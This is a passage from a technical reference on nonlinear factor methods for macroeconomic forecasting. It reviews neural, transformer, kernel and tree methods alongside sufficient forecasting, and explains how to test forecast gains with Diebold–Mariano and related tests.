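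A version with a single nonlinear factor did almost as well as the one with eight, with ratios of 0.99, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.88 over the full period. Pooling the nonlinearity into a few factors cut estimation time from 30 minutes to nine without losing accuracy, compared with an older model that estimates a separate tree function for each of the 22 series.

The federal funds rate had the largest and most consistent gains, more than 30% from 2008 to 2019. This is puzzling, because its loadings on all eight nonlinear factors are close to zero, and the nonlinear part of its equation varies less than a tenth as much as the linear part. The gains probably came from better forecasts of other series that enter the interest-rate equation, or from different linear coefficients.

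In simulations with linear data, the model forecast about as well as the linear benchmark, so its flexibility did little harm to accuracy. But the US test did not include a forecast from principal components or any other linear factor method, and it used a small panel of 22 series. The results show that nonlinear terms improved a vector autoregression. It is not yet known whether they would improve on factors from 100 or more series.

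### Supervised components from neural networks

*Supervised Dynamic Dimension Reduction with Deep Neural Network* (Luo, Han and Yu, 2026) extends Gao and Tsay's supervised dynamic components by replacing the regression of the target on each series and its lags with a neural network, which can capture a nonlinear relation between the series and the target. Another network then forecasts the target from the components and their lags.

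The benchmarks in this test included two strong linear compression methods, ordinary principal components and Gao and Tsay's method. The test covered five datasets, including climate, energy and weather data, but no macroeconomic panel. The table shows root mean squared errors relative to ordinary principal components when the same type of forecasting network, a temporal convolutional network, uses the factors.

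| Dataset | Linear supervised components | Neural supervised components |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| FinC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Light | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Weather | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from using the target, which the linear method also does. Across the five datasets and four types of forecasting network, the neural version had a lower root error than the linear one in 11 of 20 comparisons. Its advantage was larger, up to 15%, with two of the other networks.

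The method also trains one network per series. For FRED-MD, a backtest over 20 years of monthly forecasts would need about 30,000 networks for each target and horizon, which is a practical obstacle even if each one is small.

### Attention and transformers

Brini and Seregina use attention, which replaces each value in the panel with a weighted average of values across periods and series. The weights depend on how similar those periods and series are. The linear version of their model extracts principal components from the reweighted panel BZA, where Z is the original panel, B reweights the months and A reweights the series. If B and A are identity matrices, this reduces to ordinary principal components. The full version uses a transformer, a network that combines attention with nonlinear layers.

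They forecast 13 quarterly US series from 48 monthly and quarterly ones and tested the forecasts on data from 2012 to early 2025. The transformer had the lowest root mean squared error for six of the 13. The main comparison has no principal-component forecast, and its linear benchmarks are weak. One is an unrestricted least-squares regression, which has the overfitting problem described at the start of this reference. Another is an autoregression that is never updated after the training period, so its forecasts soon settle at the historical average. Even so, before the pandemic this autoregression was at least as accurate as the transformer for four of the six series on which the transformer did best overall.

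The transformer also uses data from the first two months of the quarter it forecasts, which the autoregression, the least-squares regression and two of the machine-learning benchmarks do not use. Only one benchmark, a linear regression on monthly lags, uses the same data, and it was less accurate than the transformer for all six series.

The simulations isolate the effect of nonlinearity better because they include a version of the network without activation functions. The full network's root error was 1.2% lower than that version's on linear data, 1.4% lower on mildly nonlinear data and 2.3% lower on highly nonlinear data. Since the full network gained 1.2% even on linear data, nonlinearity accounts for at most about one percentage point of the improvement.

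Snellman (2026), in *Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network*, deals with the small sample by adding a linear factor model to the training objective. The loss is the error in predicting the next period's data plus a penalty for moving away from the linear model's factor, which shrinks the transformer towards the linear benchmark instead of towards zero. With a heavy penalty, the transformer reproduces the linear factor, and with a light one it departs from that factor where doing so improves the predictions.

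Snellman tested the method on simulated datasets with one factor and 800 periods, where the true factor was known. The transformer estimated the factor more accurately than a strong benchmark, a linear dynamic factor model with a Kalman filter, on most of the datasets, often by 20%. These gains came when the data departed from the linear model with normal shocks. Snellman also applied the method to US data on industrial production, sales, labour income and hours worked, to build an index of current economic activity rather than a forecast. The index mostly agrees with the linear one and with the official recession dates.

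## Keeping linear factors and making the forecasting equation nonlinear

Most of the nonlinear methods described so far change how the panel becomes factors. A forecaster can instead keep ordinary principal components and replace the linear forecasting equation with a flexible one:

y_{t+h} = m(F_t, F_{t−1}, …, y_t, y_{t−1}, …) + ε_{t+h}

The forecaster estimates the shape of the unknown function m from the data. In a diffusion-index model, m is a weighted sum of its inputs.

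### Why a function of a few factors is affordable

One way to make m flexible is to add the squares and products of the inputs, but the number of terms then grows quickly with the number of inputs. Another is nonparametric regression, which assumes no formula for m. In its simplest form, the forecast is a weighted average of the outcomes that followed similar past months, with more weight on the most similar ones. This works only if the sample contains months that resemble the current one in every input.

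The table shows how quickly both approaches deteriorate when the inputs are independent and normally distributed. The excess error figures come from the least-squares formula at the start of this reference and are only approximate here, because squared terms are not normally distributed.

| Inputs | Terms in a quadratic equation | Excess error with 240 months (multiples of σ²) | Months out of 800 within half a standard deviation of the average on every input |
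|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.02 | 117 |
| 4 | 14 | 0.06 | 17 |
| 8 | 44 | 0.23 | fewer than 1 |
| 126 | 8,127 | no unique estimate | 0 |

The last column applies to an average month. If one of four factors is two standard deviations below its mean, as in a recession, there are only about three comparable months instead of 17.

Bruno Giovannetti made this case for factors in *Nonlinear Forecasting Using Factor-Augmented Models* (2013), and found that nonlinear estimation improved forecasts of some US series, including industrial production and employment. In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2019), Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues went further and called compression "the only way to afford nonlinear models with wide macro datasets". That claim is too strong, since heavy shrinkage can also control a large number of terms. Peter Exterkate and colleagues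 used shrinkage in 2016 when they applied kernel ridge regression, described below, to many predictors.

### Sufficient forecasting

Eight factors are already too many for nonparametric regression. Fan, Xue and Yao (2015), in *Sufficient Forecasting Using Factor Models*, therefore compress the factors once more, this time with the help of the target. They assume that the target depends on the r factors only through d weighted sums of them:

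y_{t+1} = m(φ₁'F_t, …, φ_d'F_t, ε_{t+1})

Each φ_j holds r weights. Fan and colleagues call the weighted sums of the factors sufficient predictive indices, because a forecaster who knows them learns nothing more about the target from the factors. A linear equation has one index, β'F_t, however many factors there are, but a nonlinear equation may need several.

The method finds the weights without knowing m. It uses sliced inverse regression, which Ker-Chau Li introduced in 1991 and which examines what the factors typically looked like before high, middling and low outcomes:

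1. Extract r principal components and scale them to unit variance.
2. Sort the months by the value of the target one month later, and cut the sorted list into S slices of equal size.
3. Average each factor within each slice. This gives one vector of r averages per slice.
4. Multiply each vector by its own transpose to get an r × r matrix, and average these matrices over the slices.
5. Compute the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These are the weights.
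6. Form the indices and estimate m by nonparametric regression of the target on them.

Suppose there are two factors, activity and prices, and two slices. Both factors average 0.5 before high outcomes and −0.5 before low outcomes. Each slice gives a matrix with 0.25 in every position. Its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue weights the two factors equally, so the index is their sum. The factors have a mean of zero, so the slice averages add up to zero, and S slices can therefore identify at most S − 1 indices.

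The theory requires that the expected value of any linear combination of the factors, given the indices, is a linear function of the indices. Normally distributed factors satisfy this. Under this condition, Fan and colleagues proved that the weights from an ordinary linear regression on the factors lie in the space spanned by the true weights. If there is only one index and the regression weights are not all zero, they therefore give the right index, and the forecaster only needs to replace the straight line with a curve.

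Slice averages do not detect symmetric effects, however. If a target such as volatility rises in both booms and slumps, the months before high outcomes include both, and activity averages about zero in every slice. The method then leaves out activity even though activity determines the target. Related methods avoid this by comparing the variances of the factors across slices.

Fan and colleagues report that their forecasts were more accurate than linear ones, both in simulations and for macroeconomic series. Barbarino and Bura (2017), in *A Unified Framework for Dimension Reduction in Forecasting*, applied sliced inverse regression directly to the FRED-MD panel, without assuming latent factors. The resulting forecasts were about as accurate as those of competing methods and usually needed only one or two combinations of the series, while principal components usually needed more than two.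 They also found that the panel is not normally distributed but appears to be elliptical, a broader family of distributions for which the linearity condition still holds.

### Kernel ridge regression

Let Z be a table with one row per past month, containing the factors, their lags and the target's own past. Ridge regression forecasts the target with Z_t'(Z'Z + λI)⁻¹Z'y, where λ sets the amount of shrinkage. The matrix (Z'Z + λI)⁻¹Z' equals Z'(ZZ' + λI)⁻¹, so the same forecast is

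Σ_s a_s · Z_s'Z_t, where a = (ZZ' + λI)⁻¹y

In this form, the inputs appear only as inner products between months, and a kernel can replace these products, as in kernel principal components. The forecast becomes Σ_s a_s · k(Z_s, Z_t), with a = (K + λI)⁻¹y.

For example, suppose a single factor was −2, 0 and 2 in three past months, and the outcomes that followed were 2.1, −0.7 and 2.1. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−½(Z_s − Z_t)²) and λ = 0.1, the weights a_s are about 2.05, −1.14 and 2.05. For a new month with a factor of 2, the forecast is 2.05 − 1.14 × 0.14, or 1.9. For a factor of 0, it is −0.6. A linear regression would forecast the average outcome, 1.2, for any factor value, because the line through these points is flat. The kernel forecast does not extrapolate, so for a factor of 5 it is close to zero, because no past month is similar.

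Like ordinary ridge regression, kernel ridge regression shrinks small components instead of dropping them. The Gaussian kernel depends only on the distances between observations, so if the factors have equal variance, rotating them leaves the forecast unchanged.

Jat and Padha (2025), in *Kernel Three Pass Regression Filter*, use a kernel to apply Kelly and Pruitt's three-pass filter to nonlinear transformations of the series. The filter can use other proxies for the relevant factors in place of the target. The method is supervised nonlinear compression, because the nonlinearity enters through the panel and the forecasting equation remains linear.

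The border between the two is thin. With the target as the only proxy, the factor for month t is proportional to

Σ_s k(X_s, X_t) · (y_s − ȳ)

Kernel ridge regression on the panel gives the same expression, up to scale, when λ is very large, because (K + λI)⁻¹ is then close to I/λ. The formula also shows how the filter can overfit. With a narrow Gaussian kernel, each past month is similar only to itself, so its factor is its own outcome and the in-sample fit is perfect. Jat and Padha report that their filter consistently beat linear methods at long horizons, by a wider margin than other nonlinear methods did. They also report that it stayed close to the best method at short horizons.

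### Trees that use factors

Regression trees can also serve as the forecasting equation, with factors as inputs. Single trees are unstable, so a random forest grows several hundred and averages their forecasts. Each tree is grown on a random sample of months, with a random subset of inputs available at each split. Boosting fits trees in sequence, each to the errors left by the earlier ones.

Trees can handle more than a hundred series without inverting a matrix, but each split uses only one input. A tree would need many splits to approximate the average of 100 series, and five rounds of halving leave only seven or eight of 240 months in each group. If the inputs include an activity factor, a single split on that factor is enough. But rotating the factors changes the splits, so a forest's forecasts depend on the rotation.

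### An experiment that separates four features

The revised version of *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* by Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020) separates nonlinearity from the other features that can give a machine-learning method an advantage. It starts from two linear models, an autoregression and a diffusion-index model, and changes one feature at a time:

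- Nonlinearity. Kernel ridge regression or a random forest replaces the linear equation. The inputs remain the target's past and, in the data-rich version, ordinary principal components.
- Regularisation. Instead of keeping a few components, the forecaster applies ridge regression, the lasso or a mixture of the two to all series or all components.
- Tuning. The forecaster chooses settings such as the number of factors with an information criterion, by testing on the last quarter of the sample, or by five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the sample in turn.
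- Loss function. Support vector regression ignores errors below a threshold and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size, instead of squaring them.

The 46 resulting models use FRED-MD to forecast industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and the gap between long and short interest rates, 1 to 24 months ahead. The test period runs from 1980 to 2017. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues converted each squared error into a contribution to the out-of-sample R², the share of the target's variance that a model predicts. They then regressed these values on indicators for the four features, with a separate constant for every combination of target, horizon and month. Each coefficient therefore measures how much a feature adds to R² when models forecast the same outcome.

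Nonlinearity mattered most, improving R² by up to 23 percentage points, and the gains generally increased with the horizon. Its effect was positive and significant at every horizon for industrial production and the interest-rate gap, and in most cases for the other targets.

None of the other forms of regularisation beat the linear factor model on average, and sparse models, which drop most predictors, did worse by up to 20 points. The results varied widely by variable and horizon. Relative to an autoregression, ridge regression on all components had a root mean squared error of 0.927 for industrial production twelve months ahead, compared with 0.982 for the factor model. For consumer prices two years ahead, ridge regression was much worse, at 1.212 compared with 0.858.

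Five-fold cross-validation was about as good as the Bayesian information criterion. Testing on the last 25% of the sample lowered performance by 1.3 to 1.4 points in the linear models, and across all models that used cross-validation it did worst in recessions. A plausible reason is that settings tuned on a recent expansion suit a recession badly. Changing the loss function usually made forecasts worse, so when support vector regression did well, the gain came from the kernel.

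### How large the gains are

The table gives root mean squared errors relative to an autoregression. Five-fold cross-validation selected the settings of every model shown.

| Target and horizon | Linear factors | Linear factors with ridge | Random forest on factors | Kernel ridge on factors | Kernel ridge on the target's past only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, 1 month | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.971 | 0.947 |
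| Industrial production, 12 months | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.924 | 0.914 | 0.910 |
| Unemployment, 1 month | 0.935 | 0.940 | 0.932 | 0.938 | 0.940 |
| Unemployment, 12 months | 0.930 | 0.931 | 0.854 | 0.817 | 0.869 |
| Consumer prices, 1 month | 0.941 | 0.943 | 0.936 | 0.985 | 0.931 |
| Consumer prices, 12 months | 0.873 | 0.875 | 0.868 | 0.977 | 0.827 |
| Housing starts, 1 month | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.977 |
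| Housing starts, 12 months | 1.061 | 1.064 | 0.914 | 0.933 | 0.989 |

One month ahead, neither nonlinear method applied to the factors beat linear factors by more than about 1%. At the same horizon, kernel ridge regression on factors had a root error more than a third larger than the autoregression's for the interest-rate gap. Twelve months ahead, the random forest's root error was lower than that of linear factors by 6% for industrial production, 8% for unemployment and 14% for housing starts. Part of the gain for housing starts only makes up for linear factors being less accurate than the autoregression.

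Adding shrinkage to the linear equation (the ridge column) changed almost nothing, so shrinkage alone does not explain the gains of kernel ridge regression. The factors do not always explain them either. In the last column, kernel ridge regression without any factors did as well or better for industrial production and consumer prices a year ahead. It gained from including the factors only for unemployment and housing starts.

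The pattern held in several checks, including one on quarterly US data. Replacing the random forest and kernel ridge regression with boosted trees and neural networks gave similar results, although forecasts of real activity improved less. On Canadian data the effect of nonlinearity was smaller, and when Goulet Coulombe and colleagues measured accuracy by absolute instead of squared errors, the gains of models without factors were not robust. In the abstract of the published version, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2022) add that nonlinearity helps forecast the whole distribution of outcomes.

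### When nonlinearity pays

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also let the effect of nonlinearity vary with economic conditions on the forecast date. For models with factors at horizons of 9 to 24 months, nonlinearity added 13 points of R² under average conditions. Each standard-deviation increase in macroeconomic uncertainty added another 35 points, and the same increase in financial stress added 7. Falling house prices and low interest rates also raised the gain. In the last 20 years of the test, financial stress added 20 points per standard deviation and uncertainty added 10.

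These estimates imply that nonlinearity can hurt in calm times. When uncertainty is one standard deviation below its mean and other conditions are average, the expected effect is 13 − 35, a loss of about 21 points using the unrounded estimates. The exact figure is doubtful because it assumes that the effect changes in a straight line with uncertainty, but the possible loss is a reason to combine linear and nonlinear forecasts rather than switch permanently to nonlinear ones.

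Surprisingly, the gains were larger for outcomes in expansions than in recessions. One explanation is that uncertainty is highest in the middle of a crisis, and a forecast made then for a year later often falls in the recovery. In recessions, linear factors were hard to beat at short horizons. For unemployment one month ahead, their relative root error was 0.70, against 0.75 for the random forest and 0.93 for kernel ridge regression on factors.

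### Which inputs to give a nonlinear method

Unlike least-squares forecasts, forecasts from shrinkage methods and trees change when the forecaster recombines the inputs, so the choice of inputs is part of the model. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2021), in *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter*, tested this with ten monthly US targets, six horizons and 38 years of forecasts. They ran five methods, including random forests and boosted trees, on different combinations of the transformed series, ordinary factors, untransformed levels and two kinds of moving average. One kind replaces the lags of each series with averages over increasingly long spans. The other extracts principal components from each series' own lags.

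The best set of inputs included ordinary factors in the great majority of cases, and the abstract recommends almost always including them. A forest given every series could in principle construct a factor itself, but supplying one means it doesn't have to estimate the weights from a few hundred months of data. Levels and moving averages also helped. The most accurate specification included at least one of them for eight of the ten targets one month ahead and for nine of the ten at three months. The method was nonlinear in 38 of the 47 cases where the best specification used them.

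The same study forecast average growth over a year in two ways, by predicting the average directly and by predicting each of the twelve months with its own model and averaging the forecasts. The two forecasts are identical with least squares, or with ridge regression that uses the same λ for every month, because the forecast is then a linear function of the target. They differ when each month has its own shrinkage or tree splits. Averaging the monthly forecasts was better for almost all real activity series at most horizons, and combined with regularised methods it improved predictability by as much as 30%.

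### Evidence against nonlinearity at short horizons

In the 2025 comparison by Chi and colleagues, a linear version of their neural network forecast unemployment as well as the nonlinear one. This seems to contradict the results above, but their main test is for one month ahead, where nonlinearity did not help unemployment forecasts in the earlier experiment either. Their network also used the series instead of factors, with at most two hidden layers of two, four or eight units. They used data from 1980 to 1999 to choose how nonlinear the units should be, then tested the network on later years.

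Chi and colleagues also forecast the tails of the distribution, where nonlinearity might matter more. One target was the 95th percentile of the change in unemployment, which measures how bad the next month could plausibly get. With a similar, moderate amount of shrinkage, the nonlinear network's loss from 2000 onwards was 29% below that of a constant forecast, and the linear version's was 28% below. At the 5th percentile, neither improved much on the constant. Large rises in unemployment were therefore partly predictable, but the linear model predicted them about as well as the nonlinear one.

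### Do nonlinear equations make nonlinear compression unnecessary?

Linear factors and a flexible forecasting equation work well together, so the compression step can sometimes stay linear. The earlier example, with a factor f and its standardised square g, shows when it can.

When half the series follow f and half follow g, a forecaster who keeps both linear components needs neither nonlinear compression nor a nonlinear forecasting equation. If she keeps only one, that component is a mixture of f and g, and no forecasting equation, however flexible, can separate them. For example, f + g has the same value at f = 0 and f = −1.41.

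In the other two cases, where all series follow f or only ten respond weakly to g, squaring the first component is enough. This works only because g is a function of f. If the ten series responded to an unrelated factor, a flexible equation could not recover the information lost in compression. Linear supervised compression could give those series more weight, so nonlinearity would not be the obvious remedy.

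The conclusion fails if the target depends on something that shows up only in the squares of the series, such as the turbulence in the four-series example at the start of this reference. A larger panel gives a precise measure of turbulence. Suppose 100 series each equal f plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in calm months and 2 in turbulent ones. The average squared deviation of the series from their mean is then about 1 in calm months and 4 in turbulent ones, with a chance error of about 14%.

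The experiment by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues cannot show how common such cases are, because all its factors are linear. They found the factor model to be the best form of regularisation, but they compared it with the lasso, ridge regression and mixtures of the two, not with kernel components or autoencoders.

Nonlinear compression could also make a flexible equation easier to estimate. In the earlier example of strongly curved series, linear compression needed up to nine components to describe a single latent variable. With nine inputs, fewer than one month in 800 closely resembles even an average month. If a nonlinear method could recover the latent variable accurately, the equation would need only one input, and about 300 months in 800 would closely resemble an average month.

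## Testing whether nonlinear compression helps

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues kept the factors linear and varied the forecasting equation. A test of nonlinear compression has to vary the factors and keep the equation the same, as Hauzenberger and colleagues did in their inflation test. They combined 12 compression methods, including ordinary principal components, with 5, 15 or 30 factors and four forecasting equations, for a total of 144 specifications.

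### Running the test

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the target, its transformation and the horizons before seeing any results. Hauzenberger and colleagues forecast price growth over the next one or three months, minus growth in the latest month.
2. Choose a rolling or an expanding estimation window.
3. At each forecast date, load the vintage of the panel that existed then.
4. Standardise the series, extract the factors and choose all settings again, using only the data in the window.
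5. Put each set of factors into the same forecasting equation, with the same lags of the target.
6. Score the forecasts against the outcomes.

Hauzenberger and colleagues used a rolling window of 240 months, starting with 1980 to 1999, to produce 240 monthly forecasts for 2000 to 2019. A rolling window drops old data, which helps if relationships have changed, but it limits a neural network to 240 months of training data. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, used an expanding window, which keeps all past data. A large gain that appears with only one kind of window, as in Kim and Swanson's results for sparse components, is probably not real.

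Step 4 matters more for nonlinear methods than for linear ones. If a sample includes one pandemic month 13 standard deviations from the mean, that month raises the standard deviation of the series by about 11%, but it multiplies the standard deviation of the squared series by about 4.5. A forecaster who standardised the squares over the whole sample would give them far too little weight in 2007 because of an event in 2020.

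Choosing settings such as the number of factors or the kernel width can leak information in the same way. To avoid this, the forecaster can fit the model with each candidate setting on the first 180 months of a window, compare the forecasts for the other 60, and refit the best one on all 240. Chi and colleagues kept later observations out of training, tuning and testing, but they ignored data revisions and staggered release dates.

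If the equation in step 5 shrinks its coefficients, the factors need a common scale. Otherwise, methods that produce small factors, such as diffusion maps, are at a disadvantage. Running every compression method with both a linear and a flexible equation is also worthwhile, because if nonlinear factors beat linear ones only in the linear equation, squaring the linear factors might have achieved the same gain.

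For step 6, most studies use squared errors. Hauzenberger and colleagues also report log predictive likelihoods, which evaluate the whole forecast distribution. Each month's score is the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the actual outcome. If one method's total score is 24 points higher over 240 months, its density at the outcome was about 10% higher in a typical month.

### Using vintages

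Statistical agencies revise many series, including payrolls and industrial production, but not interest rates or share prices. A test on revised data therefore makes methods that rely on the revised series look better than they are. Carriero and colleagues' *MACROCAST* cites research finding that revisions change estimates of annualised US GDP growth by more than one percentage point on average.

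Vintages also have a ragged edge because agencies publish some series later than others. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero and colleagues used data up to the month before each vintage. They repeated the last transformed value of any series that was one month behind and excluded series with longer delays. Each series entered the test with the first vintage that contained it, so the panel grew over time. They acknowledge that some hindsight remained, because they took the transformation codes from a study of the full revised sample.

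The forecaster also has to choose which version of the outcome to score forecasts against. First releases are noisy, while the latest data may reflect changes in definition that no forecaster could have known about. Hauzenberger and colleagues used the vintage from one quarter later, and Carriero and colleagues used the one from about six months later.

The main drawback of real-time testing is the short sample. FRED-MD vintages start in August 1999, so a test that runs to 2024 contains only three recessions, including the pandemic recession.

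### What each benchmark tests

| Benchmark | What a gain over it can show |
|---|---|
| Autoregression | The panel or a more flexible model adds something to the target's own past |
| Linear factors with a fixed number of components | Better compression or better tuning |
| Linear factors, tuned over the same settings | Better compression |
| Ridge regression on all series | The gain is not just from shrinkage |
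| Linear factors in a flexible equation | A nonlinear equation alone is not enough |
| The same neural network without activation functions | The gain comes from nonlinearity, not from the training procedure |

An autoregression with constant coefficients can be a weak benchmark. Hauzenberger and colleagues used one, and letting its coefficients drift over time cut its root mean squared error by 11% at the three-month horizon. A factor model with drifting coefficients could therefore beat that benchmark by 11% even if its factors did not improve the forecast.

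The most important comparison is with a linear factor model that is tuned as carefully and given as many attempts. The 144 specifications include the autoencoder at four different depths, so it gets 48 attempts, while ordinary components get 12. Even if all the methods were equally good and the attempts independent, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by about 0.6 standard errors on average.

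Recent studies have also compared factor models with pretrained time-series models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of series, often from many fields, and then applied to new series without re-estimation. In the *MACROCAST* test on 123 FRED-MD series, the median root error one month ahead, relative to an autoregression with one lag, was 0.979 for linear factors, 0.977 for Amazon's Chronos-2 and 0.971 for the paper's own model, which was adapted to each vintage. A year ahead, the figures were 1.007, 0.996 and 0.995. These small gains do not show that nonlinear compression helps, because pretrained models also differ from factor models in their training data and in many other ways.

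### A Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test of equal accuracy in 1995. Let d_t be the squared error of the linear model in month t minus that of the nonlinear model, so that positive values favour the nonlinear one. The statistic is

DM = d̄ / (s/√n)

where d̄ is the average difference over n forecasts and s is its long-run standard deviation, which allows for correlation between months. Its square is γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …), where γ_k is the covariance between differences k months apart.

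With 240 forecasts, an average difference in squared error of 0.06 and a long-run standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.5/√240, or 0.032. The test statistic is 1.86 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.06, so the gain is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. If the linear model's mean squared error is 1, the relative error is 0.94.

Ignoring the correlation between months can change the conclusion. If the differences have a monthly autocorrelation of 0.6 that fades geometrically, their long-run standard deviation is twice the ordinary one. Using the ordinary standard deviation of 0.25 in this example would give a statistic of 3.72 and a p-value of 0.0002.

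At longer horizons, the errors overlap and the test rejects too often in small samples. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which multiplies the statistic by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n]

For twelve-month forecasts and n = 240, the factor is 0.95, so the statistic falls to 1.77 and the p-value rises to about 0.08.

A nonsignificant result does not prove that the methods are equally good. If the true gain is 0.06, this test at the 5% level would detect it only about 46% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 545 monthly forecasts, or 45 years, far more than the FRED-MD vintages allow.

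The test should compare the nonlinear model directly with the linear one. The significance marks in Hauzenberger and colleagues' main tables instead compare each model with an autoregression. If the statistic against the autoregression were 2.1 for nonlinear factors and 1.5 for linear ones, only the nonlinear result would be significant at the 5% level, but the gap between the two factor models could easily be due to chance.

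### Nested models and estimated factors

Two models are nested if one is a special case of the other. A factor model becomes an autoregression if the coefficients on its factors are zero, and an equation with squared factors becomes linear if the coefficients on the squares are zero. If the extra terms are useless, the two models have the same errors in the population, so the average difference and its standard error both shrink towards zero, and their ratio need not follow a normal distribution.

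Linear and nonlinear factors are usually not nested, but if neither set predicts the target, both models reduce to the same autoregression and the problem returns.

The larger model also estimates coefficients whose true value is zero. With eight useless factors and 240 months of data, its expected squared error is about 3.5% higher than the smaller model's. Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction in 2007 that adds back the squared gap between the two forecasts. The corrected test shows whether the factors have any predictive power in the population. To learn which method would have been more accurate, a forecaster needs the uncorrected comparison. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero and colleagues used the Diebold–Mariano test even for nested models, citing simulations in which it rejected the null hypothesis slightly too rarely.

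Factor models are further complicated because the factors are estimated. Earlier research had shown that tests for nested models can still work with estimated factors, but only if the factors are strong, and the critical values are hard to compute. Margaritella and Stauskas (2024), in *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings*, adapted simpler tests by Jean-Yves Pitarakis that use the normal distribution.

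One of these tests averages the two models' squared errors over different parts of the test period, so the difference keeps a positive variance even if the models have identical errors. The statistic is

√n · (MSE₁ − MSE₂) / (φ · √(|λ₁ − λ₂|/(λ₁λ₂)))

Here MSE₁ is the smaller model's mean squared error over the first λ₁n forecasts, MSE₂ is the larger model's over the first λ₂n, and φ is the standard deviation of the larger model's squared errors. With 240 forecasts, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.65, the test uses all 240 of the smaller model's errors but only the first 156 of the larger model's. To increase the test's power, Margaritella and Stauskas add a correction based on the squared gap between the two models' forecasts, as in Clark and West's test.

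Another test, called an encompassing test, checks whether the smaller model's errors are related to the gap between the two forecasts. If they are, mixing in some of the larger model's forecast would improve accuracy. The test uses all the forecasts but weights two parts of the period unequally, which again keeps the variance positive. Margaritella and Stauskas recommend relying on this test most and treating a significant result as solid if at least one of their three other tests is also significant.

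They applied the tests to one-month-ahead forecasts of 14 FRED-MD series, comparing an autoregression with and without linear factors. For 13 series, at least one of the four tests was significant at the 5% level. This criterion is weak, since four independent tests of useless factors would give at least one significant result 19% of the time. Nine series meet the stricter rule.

The theory requires that the forecaster re-estimate the factors at every date, that factor strength α exceed 0.5, and that √T/N^α be small. In the paper's FRED-MD data, with 117 series and 772 months, this ratio is 0.24 for strong factors (α = 1) but about 1 for α = 0.7. For small samples, the paper suggests a bootstrap, which simulates the test on artificial data. The results cover principal components, not autoencoders or manifold methods. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) develops four similar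 tests for factors from the common correlated effects method, which uses averages of the series, and applies them to a euro-area dataset.

### Common errors

| Error | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the future | A forecast changes when the forecaster alters data from after the forecast date | Rebuild every step from vintages |
| One episode produces the whole gain | The running total of d_t jumps in a few months and is flat otherwise | Fluctuation test; results with and without the episode |
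| Accuracy jumps with the number of factors | Neighbouring settings have very different errors | Show all settings or average over them |
| The winner is the best of many | A different method wins in another part of the sample | Model confidence set; forecast combination |

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2024), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, measured how much information from the future can help. The training data for several of the pretrained models they tested included many of the FRED-MD series. To give the linear models a similar advantage, they re-estimated a factor model and a Bayesian vector autoregression on data up to 2022 and used them to forecast 1985 to 2019. The linear models had been about as accurate as the best pretrained models when estimated only on past data, but were clearly better when estimated with the later data.

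The leak can be hard to notice. Margaritella and Stauskas found that the code for an earlier simulation by Pitarakis estimated the factors once over the whole test period instead of at each forecast date.

For pretrained models, one solution is to test only on months after the training data ended. In *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), every method forecast 101 FRED-MD series from January 2025 to June 2026, using data up to December 2024. Developers released two of the pretrained models during the forecast period. Counting only the months from November 2025 onwards, AutoARIMA, an automatic linear method, had the lowest average error. But the test used a single forecast date and untransformed levels of the series.

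One episode can also account for an entire gain. In the Diebold–Mariano example, the differences add up to 14.4 over 240 months. If 14 of that came from the 18 months of the 2008–09 recession, the average gain in the other 222 months would be only 0.002. Log predictive likelihoods are even more sensitive to single episodes. If an outcome lies five standard deviations from the centre of a normal forecast, a normal forecast with the same centre and a 50% larger standard deviation scores 6.5 points higher in that month alone.

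Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi's 2010 fluctuation test computes the Diebold–Mariano statistic over a moving window and compares its largest value with a stricter threshold. When the window covers 30% of the test period, the 5% threshold is about 3 instead of 1.96. A gain confined to recessions may still be valuable, but it is hard to distinguish from luck because there are so few recessions.

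Forecasts from Hauzenberger and colleagues' autoencoder with one hidden layer became sharply more accurate when the number of factors rose from 29 to 30, the largest number they report. One extra factor should rarely matter that much in an equation with strong shrinkage. Repeating the training from several random starts would show whether the jump persists.

Testing many specifications makes it likely that some will look good by chance. If none of the 144 were better than the benchmark and the tests were independent, about 14 would still pass a one-sided 10% test. The best would typically have a statistic of about 2.6, which corresponds to a gain of 0.085 in the earlier example, more than the 0.06 we tested there. In practice, the specifications share data and equations, so their errors are correlated. The average number of false positives is still about 14, but there may be very few in some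 samples and dozens in others. Forecasting many series causes the same problem. With 123 series, about 12 would pass at each horizon by chance.

Dividing the 10% level by 144 would require a statistic of about 3.2, which is too strict for correlated specifications. Halbert White's reality check (2000) instead resamples the forecast errors to estimate how well the best of many methods would appear to perform if none were better than the benchmark. The model confidence set, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011, starts with all the methods and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the procedure drops the worst method and repeats the test until it no longer rejects. In large samples, the remaining set contains the best method with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If ordinary principal components are still in the set, the data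 do not rule out that they are the best method.

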